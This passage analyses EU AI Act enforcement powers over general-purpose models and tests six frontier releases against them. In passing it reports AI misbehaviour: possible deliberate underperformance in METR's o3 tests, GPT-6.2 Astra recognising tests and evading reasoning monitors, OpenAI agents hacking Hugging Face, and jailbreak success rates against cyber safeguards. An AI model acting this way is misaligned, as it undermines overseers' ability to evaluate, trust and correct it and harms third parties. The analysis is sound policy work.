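A signatory could also try to escape Measure 4.2 by withdrawing from the Code after a failed assessment. But it would then have to persuade the Commission that it could lawfully release a model it had just judged too dangerous by its own criteria.

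### How much more the Code requires than companies already did

CSET considers the safety chapter "far beyond current industry practices". The reviews it cites found that hardly any company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. If CSET is right, the Code could require even the largest developers to do a lot of extra work before a launch.

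However, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that for most of the measures in a draft of the chapter, the documents of at least five companies contained relevant passages. This suggests that most of the chapter had some precedent in the industry.

Both findings can be true, because the five companies need not be the same ones each time. Campos described companies as "cherry picking" safety practices, with none ahead on everything. Each could therefore find most of the Code familiar and still have gaps.

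Written policies can also make companies look better prepared than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. Campos and the writer of the AI Frontiers article, Henry Papadatos, are both co-authors of the paper, so these three assessments are not independent.

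The gap in release decisions is smaller than CSET's phrase suggests. Campos thinks the rules on accepting risk change little, except that they require companies to set measurable risk tiers and to stop when the risk is unacceptable. He sees bigger changes in the rules on risk estimates, insider threats and the timing of reports. Google, for example, published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 well after it released the model. The Code would have allowed a delay of at most 15 business days, and only if Google provided an interim report.

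By July 2026, OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

A European start-up with no earlier framework could copy and adapt a sample based mainly on the Code, published by METR (2025), an American organisation that tests frontier models. Finding people to carry out the framework would take longer. The Code suggests that testers should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of designing evaluation methods, or three years' work in a relevant field, and the start-up would be competing for them with much richer American companies.

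## Whether the Commission can stop a release

A company that judges its own model's risks acceptable can launch it without asking the European Commission. The AI Act has sections on conformity assessment, certificates and outside assessment bodies for high-risk AI systems, but Chapter V has nothing similar for general-purpose models. The Commission's main powers over the providers of these models are in Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101. Each article lists things the Commission "may" do, and none requires a company to wait for the Commission's decision before launching.

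### Requesting documents and testing a model

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, it can ask a provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. It can do this without suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

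The AI Office can also test the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can do so if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

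*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, explains how these tests work. The Commission can demand the same access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported this deep access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR had limited information about the model and warned that its tests might not reveal deliberate underperformance.

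The Commission must give reasons for requesting access to a model, and the provider can ask for more time. The provider can also object to an outside expert whom it considers unqualified or too close to the AI industry. The experts must keep trade secrets confidential. An evaluation does not suspend sales, so customers can keep using a model while officials test it.

### Whether officials can test a model before release

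Stan reported in August 2026 that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". If so, it could look for dangers before a launch, though it could not require the company to wait for the results.

Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention release. However, the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A finished model in its last weeks of testing seems to fit that exclusion, so on the plain wording, a company could refuse the Commission access until launch day.

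The Commission could reply that Article 52 requires companies to notify it about some models long before launch, so Chapter V must treat at least some unreleased models as general-purpose models. It could also argue that, under its guidelines, the duty to assess risks begins with the main training run, and testing the model would be a way to check that the company was meeting that duty. The first reply is stronger because it relies on an article of the Act. But a company's duty to notify the Commission before launch does not necessarily give the Commission the right to test the model then.

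The Commission would have a stronger legal case for acting on a new version of a model already on sale in Europe. If both versions came from the same training run, it would treat them as one model already on the market. A start-up's first model has no earlier version, so it is the hardest for officials to act on before launch without the company's consent. Stan's claim is therefore too broad.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

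Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page allows it to make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate":

- It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign companies.
- It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
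- It can ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The last power does not expressly require an evaluation, so the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model that the Commission had never tested. Without any test results, however, it would struggle to show that the withdrawal was necessary.

The first power does not cover the risk duties in Article 55. If a company launched a frontier model without assessing its risks, the Commission could not use this power to request an assessment. The Commission would have to evaluate the model itself, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, or seek a fine.

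Before making any of these requests, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the company. A provider of a model with systemic risk can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For example, a company might promise to give only vetted security firms access to a model's hacking abilities. If the Commission accepted, it could declare that it had no further grounds for action, and the company would avoid having to withdraw the model.

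Companies can also defend themselves before the Commission acts. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, where the Act's own safeguards are not enough, providers should have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, unless the case is urgent.

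These steps could take months. For example, the AI Office might send its first questions a week after a launch and give the company four weeks to reply. The Office might then spend two weeks reading the answers, two weeks consulting the Board and arranging access, and eight weeks testing the model. If the company then had two weeks to respond to a proposed withdrawal, 19 weeks would have passed since the launch, and a newer model might already have replaced the one under review.

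A company that runs a model on its own computers could withdraw it quickly. A company that had published the model's parameters could take down its own copy but could not retrieve those that other people had downloaded, so the Commission would have to act before the release to prevent the model from spreading.

### Emergency measures

The July regulation gives the Commission a faster route through Article 5(3), which allows it to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act. It must also find that the evidence, on first examination, points to an infringement (a prima facie finding). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026,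 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The power to impose interim bans is the closest the Commission has to a power to block a launch, but a company could challenge its legal basis by arguing that legislators never granted it. The regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which require the Commission to set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither these articles nor Articles 91 and 93 mention interim bans.

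The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only adds a procedure for urgent cases. But Article 93 provides for requests, and a company has a serious argument that the regulation's power to issue orders goes beyond procedure. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

Even if the power is valid, the Commission would need evidence that the company had infringed the Act before putting the model on the market. A company that had failed to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold would already have broken the law. But a company accused of not assessing the model's risks properly could argue that this duty did not apply until release.

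The Commission might also learn of the danger too late, because even a company that signed the Code of Practice might not send its Model Report until launch day. An employee could warn the AI Office earlier through its whistleblower tool.

Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures could also cover models already on sale, and to allow such measures after proceedings had opened. The final text includes neither change. It also sets no limit on how long an interim measure can last, which could matter a lot to a start-up with one product.

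### Fines

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists three other grounds: breaking the Act's relevant rules, failing to answer a request for information correctly, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For two invented companies, it works out as follows:

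| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 per cent |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15 per cent |

The smaller company could therefore lose five times as large a share of its turnover. Article 99, which covers fines for breaches of other parts of the Act, instead caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at whichever limit is lower, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains. If that rule applied to the company with €100 million in turnover, its maximum fine would be €3 million.

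Article 101 has no such rule for small providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must set a proportionate fine and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a small company might pay far less than €15 million. The Commission must also consider any commitments the company made under the Code or in a structured dialogue.

The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company before it can impose a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can ask to see the Commission's file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may see some confidential documents. If the company challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

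The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

It is less clear what happens if a company pays a fine and keeps selling the model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which are fines that accumulate until a company complies. But Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation specified when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be, and the final regulation does not either. The Commission might be able to make a new request and fine the company again for ignoring it.

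### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Henna Virkkunen described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

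The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Some of the most advanced developers received no safety request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission for months.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. European developers were therefore among the first to receive questions, but no company had to take a model off the market to answer them.

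Euractiv reported that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. Article 101 does not require a second request, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

### The AI Office's capacity

Testing a frontier model takes far more specialists than reading replies to a questionnaire. The AI Office has some scientific support for such tests. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It gives no staff numbers, so it does not show whether the Office is close to the 200 people that the Code's chairs wanted.

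Outside evaluators are also scarce. Uuk proposed that people should be able to move straight from AI companies into evaluating models for the Commission until August 2028, because so few others were qualified. Under the final regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's recent ties to AI companies, but those ties do not automatically disqualify the expert.

Under the Act, a company does not have to wait for the Office to examine its model before releasing it, so a shortage of staff in Brussels would not hold up launches the way it could if companies needed a licence. An understaffed Office is more likely to miss a dangerous release or react to it late.

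### Whether the threat of enforcement deters companies

The Commission's powers could prevent releases even if it never issued an order, because a company has to guess how officials will later judge its safety work and cannot get a binding answer before launch. The commitments under Article 93 come closest to one, but they are part of a dialogue about measures the Commission may request. Even after closing a case, the Commission can reopen it if the systemic risks change significantly. A company that hears nothing in the first few months also cannot assume that the Commission won't act later.

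The possible fine is large for a start-up but may be small compared with the cost of a frontier model. At an assumed price of €2 an hour per chip, running 10,000 chips for 12 weeks costs about €40 million. A company that had already spent this would have a strong reason to launch, even if it saw a small chance of a €15 million fine. Losing the European market could cost it more, especially if most of its customers were there. These risks are therefore more likely to discourage a company or its investors before training, when they can still save the money.

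In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a "collaborative, staged and proportionate" approach, but adds that companies should approach the AI Office themselves if they want to benefit from it.

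The Commission's conduct so far supports this reply. In August it sent copyright questions to companies that had ignored its informal approaches, but spared some developers that were already talking to it about safety. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known to have used any formal power against providers except requests for information. A company that cooperated had little reason to expect a sudden ban or a maximum fine.

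But four months is a short record, and the Commission can change its policy without changing the law. It may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their safety incidents, which would give other companies a better idea of how it handles a serious dispute. Dialogue also takes staff time. OpenAI can assign lawyers and safety specialists to it, while a start-up might have to use the few people who are preparing its model for launch.

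Fear of enforcement is therefore most likely to deter a small European company that has not yet trained its model and has no working relationship with the AI Office. It is much less likely to stop an established developer that has a finished model and staff already in contact with the Office.

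## Six frontier releases tested against the rules

This section uses six releases, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, to estimate what the AI Act would have changed in practice. The first four came out before the duties for new models began in August 2025, so for each of them we assume that a European company released the same model on the same day. The company has signed the Code of Practice and has today's duties, but "state of the art" means what testers could do at the time. The last two came out when the duties already applied to any new model on the European market.

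The same five questions apply to each release:

- Did training use more than 10^25 FLOP?
- Did the company have its documentation ready at launch?
- Did it have a written policy for deciding which risks to accept?
- Did outside experts test the model before launch?
- Could the company credibly defend the remaining risks as acceptable?

| Model and developer | Over the threshold | Documentation | Risk policy | Outside tests | Acceptable risks |
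|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Very likely | Much of it undisclosed | No | Yes | Yes, by 2023 standards |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | Mostly, but little on data | No | Partly | Probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Very likely | Published late | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Very likely | Published late | Draft only | None disclosed | Not shown at launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Very likely | Mostly, but little on data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for vetted partners |
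| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Very likely | System card at launch | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

The rules would not necessarily have stopped a model that got a "no". A company without a risk policy, for example, could have written one while the model was training. The rough estimates of delay below therefore count only the time the rules would have added to what the company spent anyway.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

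OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It has never disclosed how much computation it used to train the model, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022 and spent about six months testing the model and making it safer. More than 50 outside experts took part. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. The Center's tests were unusually thorough by the standards of early 2023, but they would fall short of what the Code now expects because the Center did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model.

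OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training methods from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The Act would have let it keep most of this from the public, because only the authorities see the required technical documentation, and they must keep it confidential. But the Act also requires a public summary of training content, which OpenAI would have had more reason to resist. The New York Times sued the company over its training data in December 2023.

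OpenAI also had no written risk policy until it published its Preparedness Framework at the end of 2023. But six months was enough time to write one, and much longer than the 20 business days the Code suggests for testing.

GPT-4 may have reached the European market five weeks before its official launch on 14 March. Microsoft confirmed that day that its new Bing chatbot, which it had opened to people on a waiting list on 7 February, was already running on GPT-4. If any of those people were in Europe, OpenAI would have needed a finished risk assessment by 7 February. The rules might have delayed Bing by a few weeks, but they would probably not have affected the March launch. Confidence in that verdict is fairly high.

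Llama 3.1 405B is a harder case because anyone could download it. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, after training it with nearly four times the threshold amount of computation. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described the architecture and training in far more detail than OpenAI had for GPT-4, but gave little information about where the data came from.

Court filings unsealed in January 2025, in a lawsuit by American authors, revealed that Meta had approved the use of LibGen, a library of pirated books, to train Llama 3. A European company could not have relied on the exception for text and data mining, which covers only works the developer can lawfully access, so it would have had to leave the pirated books out from the start. It would have had to use less data or pay for licences, but this would not necessarily have delayed the launch.

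Meta also ran two studies to test whether the model would help an attacker. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted simulated cyberattacks. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning fictional biological or chemical attacks. Meta found no significant advantage in either study over using the internet alone.

These results mattered more than they would have for GPT-4 because Meta could not recall downloaded copies or stop people from retraining them. Its argument for release therefore had to depend almost entirely on what the model could not do. The evidence was reasonable for 2024, though a study of 62 people can easily miss a modest effect.

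Meta published no risk policy until February 2025. Outside specialists helped with its safety work, but Meta ran the main studies itself. A signatory would have needed independent experts to repeat the most important tests, preferably on a version retrained not to refuse requests. If that took 20 business days and overlapped only slightly with Meta's own work, the rules would have delayed the release by about a month. Confidence in this estimate is medium because Meta might have arranged the tests earlier if the law had required them.

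### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google and xAI released their models before publishing their safety findings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to subscribers and developers and within days to everyone. It did not publish a model card at launch, saying the release was "experimental". It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

The label would not have helped Google under the Act, because offering a chatbot to the public puts its model on the market. Google has not disclosed how much computation it used to train the model, but the Code's chairs named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of the models they had in mind.

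Google published its first model card slightly later than the Code's longest extension for a Model Report would have allowed. This was mainly a failure of public disclosure. The company had a risk policy and had already run most of its tests, so it could probably have met the deadline.

The findings also did not suggest that Google should have withheld the model. It had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, but not the higher, critical level in Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

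Outside testing is the more likely cause of delay. Google told Time magazine that it gave the model to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) only after the release. It said other outside groups had tested the model but did not name them, so it is hard to judge whether they would have satisfied the Code. More outside tests might have delayed the launch by up to three weeks (medium confidence). Google could have avoided this delay by bringing in testers earlier, at little cost to a company of its size.

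xAI, which later signed the Code's safety chapter, would have had more to do. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the Code, and released no safety report. On Epoch AI's estimate, training had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He works for a competitor, but xAI had indeed published nothing that would let outsiders judge the risks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities.

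On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card and the final version of a risk policy it had released in draft in February. According to the card, Grok 4 did better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge, and xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. A model like that can still be safe enough to release, but the company needs to show that the filters work.

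xAI published the documents six weeks after launching Grok 4, and that gap is the best available measure of how far it was from being ready. Independent tests could have added another month, or less if they had overlapped with the writing. The rules would therefore have delayed Grok 4 by roughly six to ten weeks, and we can be fairly confident that there would have been some delay. The estimate could be too long if xAI finished the documents earlier and was in no hurry to publish them.

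In reality, all four models reached the market before 2 August 2025, Grok 4 by just over three weeks, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. This ability could help defenders fix the flaws or help criminals break in.

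The British institute confirmed much of this. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

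The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

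Mythos does well on most of the checklist. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages on the day it announced the model. Outside testers, including government bodies, examined the model for the Code's four default risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The card omits the amount of computation used in training, but Mythos is Anthropic's most capable model and is very unlikely to be below the threshold.

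The gap in Anthropic's disclosure is the training data, which the company described in a few general paragraphs. Maynard's July 2026 count of published training-data summaries included none from Anthropic. If Mythos was on the European market in April, Anthropic was probably already breaking the rule that requires a summary at launch.

Whether Mythos was on the EU market is disputed. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted that the Act covered a model its developer had blocked in Europe, even if someone used it to hack European computers. CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before release.

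The second argument is weaker than the first. Glasswing's partners used Mythos to secure their own software, which looks more like using a product than helping to develop one. Anthropic could more easily argue that it had not supplied the model to anyone in the Union, at least at first.

That argument became harder to make as the programme grew. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic extended access to another 150 companies in 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also get access. Even a few European customers can be enough to put a model on the market.

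If the Act did apply, Anthropic already had to notify the Commission and meet Chapter V's other obligations, including those for models with systemic risk, but the Commission could not yet fine it for a breach.

The Commission preferred to rely on Anthropic's signature of the Code. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said in April that signatories had to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). This is a fair reading of the Code, which also covers development. But signing the Code is voluntary and cannot bring a model under the Act if the Act does not already cover it.

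### Whether the rules explain the limited release

Some lawyers regard Mythos as an early example of how the rules will affect releases. In May 2026, Kuśmierz wrote in *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* that guidance on systemic risk recommends vetting users, staging access and limiting the publication of parameters, which "is exactly what Anthropic appears to be doing". He expected other companies to delay public access to their best models in the same way.

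Samwald and colleagues list, among the Code's safeguards, access for vetted users that widens gradually as the company monitors how they use the model. Anthropic followed this pattern. By mid-June, about ten weeks after the announcement, it had publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, although the US government soon ordered that version offline.

But the rules did not necessarily cause Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its own safety policy. It attributed the decision to the model's cyber abilities and a wish to give defenders a head start, and did not cite European law as a reason. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CEPS also treats the restraint as Anthropic's choice and doubts that the EU has the power to make it the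 norm.

OpenAI had also signed the Code, but it released GPT-5.5 more widely than Mythos Preview was released, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* say GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the models were similar, the Code is unlikely to explain why the two companies made opposite decisions. However, the newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, and the companies' safeguards may also have differed.

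The Commission had little influence in any case. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that officials were still waiting for access to Mythos in May, and that Regnier said they would get it "if needed" once their powers began in August. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

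Someone more favorable to the rules could answer that the Code is meant to work through companies' own judgment. It obliges a signatory to set criteria and keep to them, so a company that restrains itself is doing what the drafters intended. This argument has some merit. Anthropic had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as large-scale harm. A widely available tool for breaking into operating systems could plausibly cause damage on that scale.

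The Code also lists cyberattacks as a default risk, whereas Anthropic's own policy did not make them decisive. In its assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It discussed cyberattacks separately. Under the Code, a European company that had built Mythos and wanted to release it to everyone in April would have had to explain why the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable. With findings like Anthropic's, it would have struggled to do so without stronger safeguards.

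Anthropic's own judgment therefore explains what happened, and the verdict for the actual release is "unaffected", with fairly high confidence. If a less cautious company had built the same model, the rules would probably have restricted its release to vetted users for two or three months, roughly how long Anthropic took to prepare a public version.

A European developer would probably have chosen different partners for early access. CEPS names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among those who had it and notes that ENISA spent weeks asking for it. A European developer would have had good reasons to include ENISA and European banks or energy companies from the start. A restricted release can still leave Europeans without a model, and who gets access depends partly on where the developer is based.

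### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is the only one of the six released after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI launched it on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It also rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

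OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with the same "Critical" rating on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

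OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its protections. After some of its agents hacked Hugging Face, it also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until late August. The Commission's powers began the same summer, but OpenAI attributed the delays to its own framework and the Hugging Face incident. A frontier company may therefore accept a delay of this length without an order from the Commission.

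The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a much harder network than the one it had used for Mythos. The network, called Zero Energy, followed many of the usual defensive practices, and its builders had not planted a weakness for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
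|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. With those caveats, AISI considered that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

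The rating alone does not rule out a release, because the Code's test applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined refusals with automatic filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. It also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

How good these safeguards are is hard to say. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

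1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

In practice the attempts are not independent, and a user who gets past the refusals still faces the filters and may lose their account. But the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be a convincing defence for a model this capable.

GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than its predecessor in some respects. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were easier to get around in some tests. The company then adjusted what the model refuses. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Under the Code, these findings would be reasons for a larger safety margin.

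Some of the outside testing came late. AISI ran its cyber tests from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday. That left one full working day before the launch to respond if the results had been less favourable. The results are unlikely to have surprised OpenAI, though, because it had also tested the model itself and AISI had previously tested GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had to meet the Act's duties from the day European customers could use the model, and as a signatory it had also promised to follow the Code. AISI's results for the two models differed, so OpenAI probably could not treat GPT-6.2 Astra as "similarly safe or safer" than GPT-6 Astra for cyber risk and needed a new assessment of that risk. The exception might still have applied to biology, where Mowshowitz describes slightly lower scores on the "High"-level tests and a small improvement on the "Critical"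 ones.

The Model Report had to cover more than OpenAI's public card normally would. According to Samwald and colleagues, it must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which matters because OpenAI rates the model "High" for self-improvement. After launch, the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. The exceptions for models similarly safe to an earlier one do not help much, because the new model is strongest in the area of cyber risk.

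As of early December, there was no public record of the Commission ordering any change to the model. The rules do not seem to have affected the release (medium confidence). OpenAI may have privately made changes in response to the AI Office, and the Commission could still find the safeguards inadequate.

### How strictly to read "acceptable"

The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, and the Code leaves companies to justify their own. On a lenient reading, a company may release a model if it has used the best available safeguards and the remaining risk is not much higher than that of models people can already use. On a strict reading, the company must have good evidence that the safeguards will hold against determined attackers, and must restrict the release if that evidence is poor.

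The Code gives some support to both readings. It calls for measures to be proportionate to the risk, but it also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The third column below follows the lenient reading.

| Model | What happened | Effect of the rules | Confidence | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Public launch | Unaffected | Fairly high | Unaffected |
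| Llama 3.1 405B | Parameters published | Delayed by about a month | Medium | Restricted at first to access through an interface |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public launch | Delayed by up to three weeks | Medium | Much the same |
| Grok 4 | Public launch | Delayed by six to ten weeks | Fairly high | Also restricted if the filters proved weak |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners only | Unaffected | Fairly high | Unaffected, but no public version without stronger safeguards |
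| GPT-6.2 Astra | Public launch | Unaffected | Medium | Delayed, or restricted to vetted users for cyber work |

The outcomes for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely depend on how the rules are read. Neither company had found a danger serious enough to keep its model from the public, and the rules would mostly have changed the order in which the developers did the work. Grok 4 would have been late on either reading because xAI could not show at launch that it had done what the Code requires.

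The result for Llama depends more on how strictly one reads the standard. A lenient reader can point to Meta's two studies and to closed models of similar ability that the public could already use. A strict reader would answer that the studies were small, and that Meta could not correct a mistake once people had the parameters. Under the strict reading, Meta would have had to keep the model behind an interface until it had better evidence. That would have defeated much of the purpose, because Meta wanted developers everywhere to download and adapt the model.

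GPT-6.2 Astra is the most borderline case. On the strict reading, its weaker resistance in some tests and its ability to recognise tests would count heavily against a public launch, and OpenAI would have needed more time or tighter limits on cyber work. On the lenient reading, the fact that GPT-6 Astra had already been on the market for eleven weeks with the same rating counts in favour of a launch. The AI Office's July warning about "marginal-risk" clauses suggests that it would not accept that comparison by itself.

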